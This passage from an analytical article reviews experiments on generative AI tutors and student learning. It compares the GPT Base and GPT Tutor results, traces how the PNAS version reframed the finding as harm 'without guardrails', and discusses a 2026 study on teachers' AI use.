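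Li and colleagues write that their results "contradict" the negative findings of other major studies, including the Turkish one, but the contradiction is weaker than they suggest. Most of the instructors in their trial required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, which is close to how GPT Tutor worked and the opposite of GPT Base. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use chatbots on their own, so the trial measured the benefit of adding designed tools rather than the benefit of using AI over not using it. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra thought and support that went into the courses.

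### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | AI help | Effect on tests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Maths practice in class | Answers on request | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Maths practice in class | Hints | −0.01 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions online | Correct answers on request | −0.19 SD |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Homework in all subjects | Students' own choice | −1.4 SD (monthly exams) |
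| Rismanchian and colleagues | Maths on ALEKS | Students' own choice, not observed | 25% lower odds on word problems |
| Contractor and Reyes | New topic and essay | Ordinary ChatGPT | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD after a week |
| Li and colleagues | University courses | Tools designed by instructors | +0.32 SD |

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how much of the work students handed over to AI. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers. Those people later solved 65% of problems on their own, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints and 77% for the control group. In China, 81% of AI users finished homework much faster than even the fastest non-users, and the losses were concentrated among them. At Middlebury, 61% of the students who used ChatGPT used it only for help such as explanations. Seven students (9%)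 used it only to do the work for them, which is too few to show whether they learned less.

People chose these habits themselves, so the comparisons may partly reflect other differences between them. The same problem underlies a dispute over the Chinese study. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores, and The Economist took the study to suggest that AI can help those who use it intelligently. Benjamin Riley, in *The 50 Percent Problem* (2026), replied that controlling for study time removes the main harm, which is that students stop studying. He also asked Strömberg about the AI users who appeared to do best, those who spent at least 75 minutes on homework. There were 20 of them, each for a single month. Riley dismissed the Middlebury experiment as a "point-in-time" study, an objection that would also rule out the Turkish one.

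Experiments that randomly assign how learners use AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners away from having the AI do the work, including the Turkish comparison of GPT Tutor with GPT Base. In four, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In one of the other two, a specially built programming tutor did no better than ChatGPT, and in the other, written advice on using AI well did not raise exam scores.

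The task matters too. The Turkish students practised methods they had already been taught, on problems with short answers that they could copy for marks. The Middlebury students were new to their topic, which is when an explanation is most useful. They earned lottery tickets for correct test answers and had little to gain by finishing early. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Students at home can stop when the assignment is done, as many in China seem to have. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

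The effect of the tool's design is harder to assess. Li and colleagues credit their gains to instructors designing tools for their own classes, but GPT Tutor produced no gain even though the Turkish school's teachers had written its material. The university tools did more than give hints, ran for a whole term and could be improved during it, and the trial was too small to show which of these helped. Restricting access does not reliably help either. In a Berlin experiment that Contractor and Reyes include in their average, students who could use an AI tutor throughout a study session gained 0.34 SD over those with only a textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor gained 0.13 SD, which was not statistically significant.

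## The PNAS version and the change of framing

Bastani and colleagues had narrowed their claim by the time most of these experiments appeared. PNAS published their article in volume 122, issue 26, dated 1 July 2025, as "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning: Evidence from high school mathematics". The new title added the condition "without guardrails" and a subtitle naming the subject and level of schooling. It kept "can harm" and still did not mention that the evidence came from one school.

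The paper's SSRN page, last revised on 1 April 2026, also has the new title and abstract. The manuscript has grown from 59 pages to 68, but the page still gives the date of writing as 15 July 2024. A new reader could easily assume that the study always had its present title.

In the remarks that Dolan quoted in 2026, Sungu did not explain the change. Barshay reported, in the column that KQED reprinted, that the old title was meant to warn parents and educators about freely available chatbots, which GPT Base imitated. The new title also suits that purpose.

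### The two abstracts

The PNAS version also rewrites much of the abstract. It keeps the 48%, 127% and 17% figures but introduces and interprets them differently.

| | Working paper (2024) | PNAS version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for testing two tools | None given | "To understand the differential impact of tool design on learning" |
| What does the harm | "access to GPT-4" | "unfettered access to GPT-4" |
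| How students behave | "Our results suggest that students attempt to use GPT-4 as a 'crutch'" | "Without guardrails, students attempt to use GPT-4 as a 'crutch'" |
| Closing warning | "we must be cautious when deploying generative AI" | "decision-makers must be cautious about design choices" |

The experiment had included both tools from the beginning, although the PNAS version was the first to state comparing their designs as an aim. But its closing warning points readers towards a different decision. A head teacher who took the 2024 warning seriously might have kept AI out of lessons for a while. The 2025 warning suggests choosing a tool that gives hints, advice that depends much more on the GPT Tutor result.

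"Unfettered" is a strong word for the access GPT Base students had. They could not open other websites or programs, and a teacher and a staff member watched the room. The GPT Base prompt told GPT-4 to tutor them but did not tell it to withhold answers. A teacher who asks an ordinary chatbot to "act as a tutor" may therefore be giving students what the PNAS title calls AI without guardrails.

Some of the changes made the abstract less cautious. In 2024, Bastani and colleagues introduced the crutch explanation with "our results suggest", but in the PNAS version they stated it as fact, although the evidence for it was indirect. They also wrote in the new abstract that they had given nearly a thousand students access to AI tutors, but 320 of the 839 students in the main sample were in the control group and had no access.

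The PNAS version also keeps the sentence that is easy to misquote. It still names GPT Base only in brackets, though the word "unfettered" now follows directly.

The working paper's discussion section had no passage on limitations. Dolan's article on the PNAS version reported several that he attributed to the researchers. One was that AI might have different effects in other subjects, such as writing, which has no objective marking criteria. The researchers also suggested that a more advanced tutor that takes the initiative with students might eventually improve learning.

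### Guardrails before the new title

The idea behind the new title was already in the working paper, though few people who saw only the 2024 title would have guessed it. Bastani and colleagues wrote at the end of their introduction that developers and schools must deploy such tools "with appropriate guardrails when learning is important", and in the results section that AI can degrade learning "particularly when appropriate safeguards are absent".

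Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, included the condition in its headline, "Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education". The article refers to the paper as "Generative AI Can Harm Learning", so Wharton was probably describing the study this way before the authors renamed it.

In the article, Hamsa Bastani talks more about users' habits than about the design of tools. She told Knowledge at Wharton that AI can be "a huge benefit" to people who treat it as an assistant, do the higher-level work themselves and check its output. She said the trouble starts when people use it "sort of lazily" and trust it completely. According to the article, she thought students were too optimistic about AI and teachers too dismissive of it because nobody had trained either group to use it well.

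The experiment tested whether redesigning the tool would help, but not whether training students to use AI responsibly would have protected those who used GPT Base. Students given the redesigned tool behaved differently without any such training. The experiment also surveyed students but not teachers, so Bastani's view of teachers must come from elsewhere.

### What the guardrails did

The claim that AI harms learning without guardrails rests on the exam scores of students who used GPT Base, which were 5.4 points lower than the control group's. The implied claim that guardrails prevent this harm rests on the 5.0-point gap between those students and the ones who used the tool with guardrails. The paper's main table compares each tool with the control group but not with the other tool. If the two estimates were independent, their standard errors would give this gap a 95% interval from about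 0 to 10 points. The true interval is probably narrower because both estimates use the same control group. So the guardrails probably protected students, but the experiment does not measure the size of the effect precisely.

The experiment gives no sign that GPT Tutor's guardrails improved learning, despite that group's very high practice scores. One possible reason, suggested by its prompt, is that GPT Tutor told students whether their answers were right and could give hints that included the next step beyond what they had worked out. A persistent student could have collected much of a solution one step at a time. That would raise practice scores without teaching much, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

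The experiment also cannot show which guardrail mattered, because it tested them only together. Bastani and colleagues wrote that GPT Tutor's advantage over GPT Base on practice problems "illustrates the added benefits of problem-specific teacher inputs", but the other guardrails could have contributed.

Separating them would require testing at least two more tools. One would have the correct solutions and give them on request. The chatbot that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 worked roughly like that, and people who had used it still did worse on their own. This suggests that correct solutions are not enough, although the participants were adults working on fractions. The other tool would give hints but have no solutions from teachers. This one matters more to most schools, because few teachers have time to write a worked solution and a list of likely errors for every exercise.

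Guardrails made only of instructions can also fail. One instructor in the trial at 19 universities told Li and colleagues about changing an AI tool's prompt several times, but "it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". Someone choosing an AI tutor for a school would need to try to get answers out of it, because the prompt shows only what the designers intended.

### How later papers describe the result

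Researchers who cite the study now usually describe it in terms of guardrails, and most report the main result correctly. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper about training primary school teachers, says that "learning-oriented guardrails" largely prevented the harm. It treats the experiment as evidence by analogy, which is appropriate because the Turkish students were in high school.

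Other summaries simplify the guardrails. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes GPT Tutor as a version that gave hints instead of answers and "largely removed this harm". Contractor and Reyes likewise mention only that its prompt withheld direct answers. Both descriptions are accurate but omit the teachers' solutions, so a reader would credit the hints alone.

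*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, wrongly says that GPT Tutor made students explain their reasoning "before revealing answers". GPT Tutor did ask students to show their work, but its prompt forbade it to reveal the full solution even after they did. The difference matters because a tool that eventually gives the answer might reward students for typing a perfunctory explanation and waiting.

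Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, give the most careful account of the Turkish experiment. They built an AI tutor for business students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, and used the experiment to explain why the tutor should encourage students to do their own work. They noted that the safeguards had reduced the loss, but warned against reading this as proof of a gain in learning. They also acknowledged that they had not yet tested their own tutor's effect on learning. The tutor's quizzes offer hints that do not give the answer away, but a student who skips a question sees the explanation without having tried.

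*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, uses "without guardrails" to express a general worry about dependency and shortcuts rather than to describe the experiment. It recommends constraints including a ban on supplying answers, prompts to reflect, and rules about when to involve a human. GPT Tutor had the ban but no rules about involving a human, so its exam result is little evidence of how the full set of constraints would perform.

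Li and colleagues, who include two of the original authors, Bastani and Sungu, have since framed the problem differently. They open their paper on the university trial by citing the PNAS version and two other studies for the claim that students do worse with "generic chatbots or centrally designed AI tools". GPT Base fits the first description, but GPT Tutor did no measurable harm, even though the researchers designed its prompts centrally, using material from the school's teachers. Li and colleagues emphasize who designs the tool, whereas the PNAS title emphasizes guardrails, which a tool designed by an instructor may lack.

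Sungu has also helped to test what a tutor needs beyond withholding answers. In a 2026 working paper on computer-assisted mathematics practice, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, including Sungu, studied a mastery approach that aimed for three correct answers in a row. More students reached that target, but the approach alone did not improve their results on a later test. Building AI into the mastery routine produced the most encouraging results, though the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material that students had practised. The researchers concluded that AI tutoring is most useful within a structure that helps students learn from their mistakes.

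### "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching"

In June 2026, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth released the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Its title follows the pattern of the 2024 original and doesn't mention guardrails. This time the teachers had the AI, and the researchers measured outcomes for those teachers' students.

The experiment ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey, and the analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students. Teachers in the same department often share materials, as the Australian education blog publicanpolicy explains in *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, so the researchers randomly assigned 85 whole subject departments across 14 schools. One group of departments carried on as usual, a second received a tool built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and a third received the tool plus weekly emails encouraging its use.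 The tool drew on a database of official curriculum materials and had ready-made settings for tasks such as planning lessons and correcting misconceptions. Teachers had an hour of training.

Students whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. This measure of motivation fell by 0.11 SD, and by more where teachers had used AI heavily before the experiment. Average exam scores did not change significantly. But exam scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD among students of teachers whose classes had previously scored below those of colleagues in the same department, according to Kirschner in *Efficient ≠ Good*. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable loss.

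Sungu's explanation resembles the one for GPT Base. He told Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, that teachers "might be using AI as a crutch". About two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the tool were about producing materials such as homework and exams, and the median conversation contained only two prompts. These figures fit the explanation but cannot confirm it, because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, and a teacher who typed two prompts may have spent an hour rewriting the result.

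The lack of an average effect on exam scores is only limited reassurance, because many students already scored near the maximum, which makes changes hard to detect. The researchers also did not measure motivation before the experiment, so they could not check that the groups started out equally motivated. Teachers in the control group could use any other AI, so the study measured the effect of offering one particular tool. "Harm teaching" is a broad description of a modest fall in motivation and lower exam scores among some teachers' students. The 2024 title fit its evidence more closely, because it described an average loss on an exam.

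But adding "without guardrails" would not have made this title more accurate, because the tool already had features meant to support good teaching, and teachers had some training in using it. In that respect it was closer to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base.

Barshay linked the new study to the old one, which she described as research on how "students' use of AI is harming learning". The PNAS version had been out for a year by then, but her summary left out "without guardrails" and "can", both of which are in its title. FutureEd republished her column as *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, which is closer to what Sungu and colleagues measured.

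"Generative AI Can Harm Learning" sounds more negative about AI than its authors are. Pedro De Bruyckere (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, stressed that they do not argue against AI in education. In Barshay's column, Sungu, one of the authors, warned against dismissing AI as "terrible", and Barshay wrote that helping teachers use it well would require training, better interfaces and guardrails.

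Kirschner objects to that kind of response. He complains that people promote AI in schools before there is evidence for it, then blame the implementation or promise a better version when evidence of harm arrives. His complaint applies to any claim that AI is harmful only without guardrails, since each new harm can be taken as proof that the guardrails were missing or too weak. The PNAS version has a good answer, because it tested a tool with guardrails and found no measurable loss. Sungu and colleagues have no such comparison for teachers. They tested only one variation on their tool, a weekly email encouraging teachers to use it.
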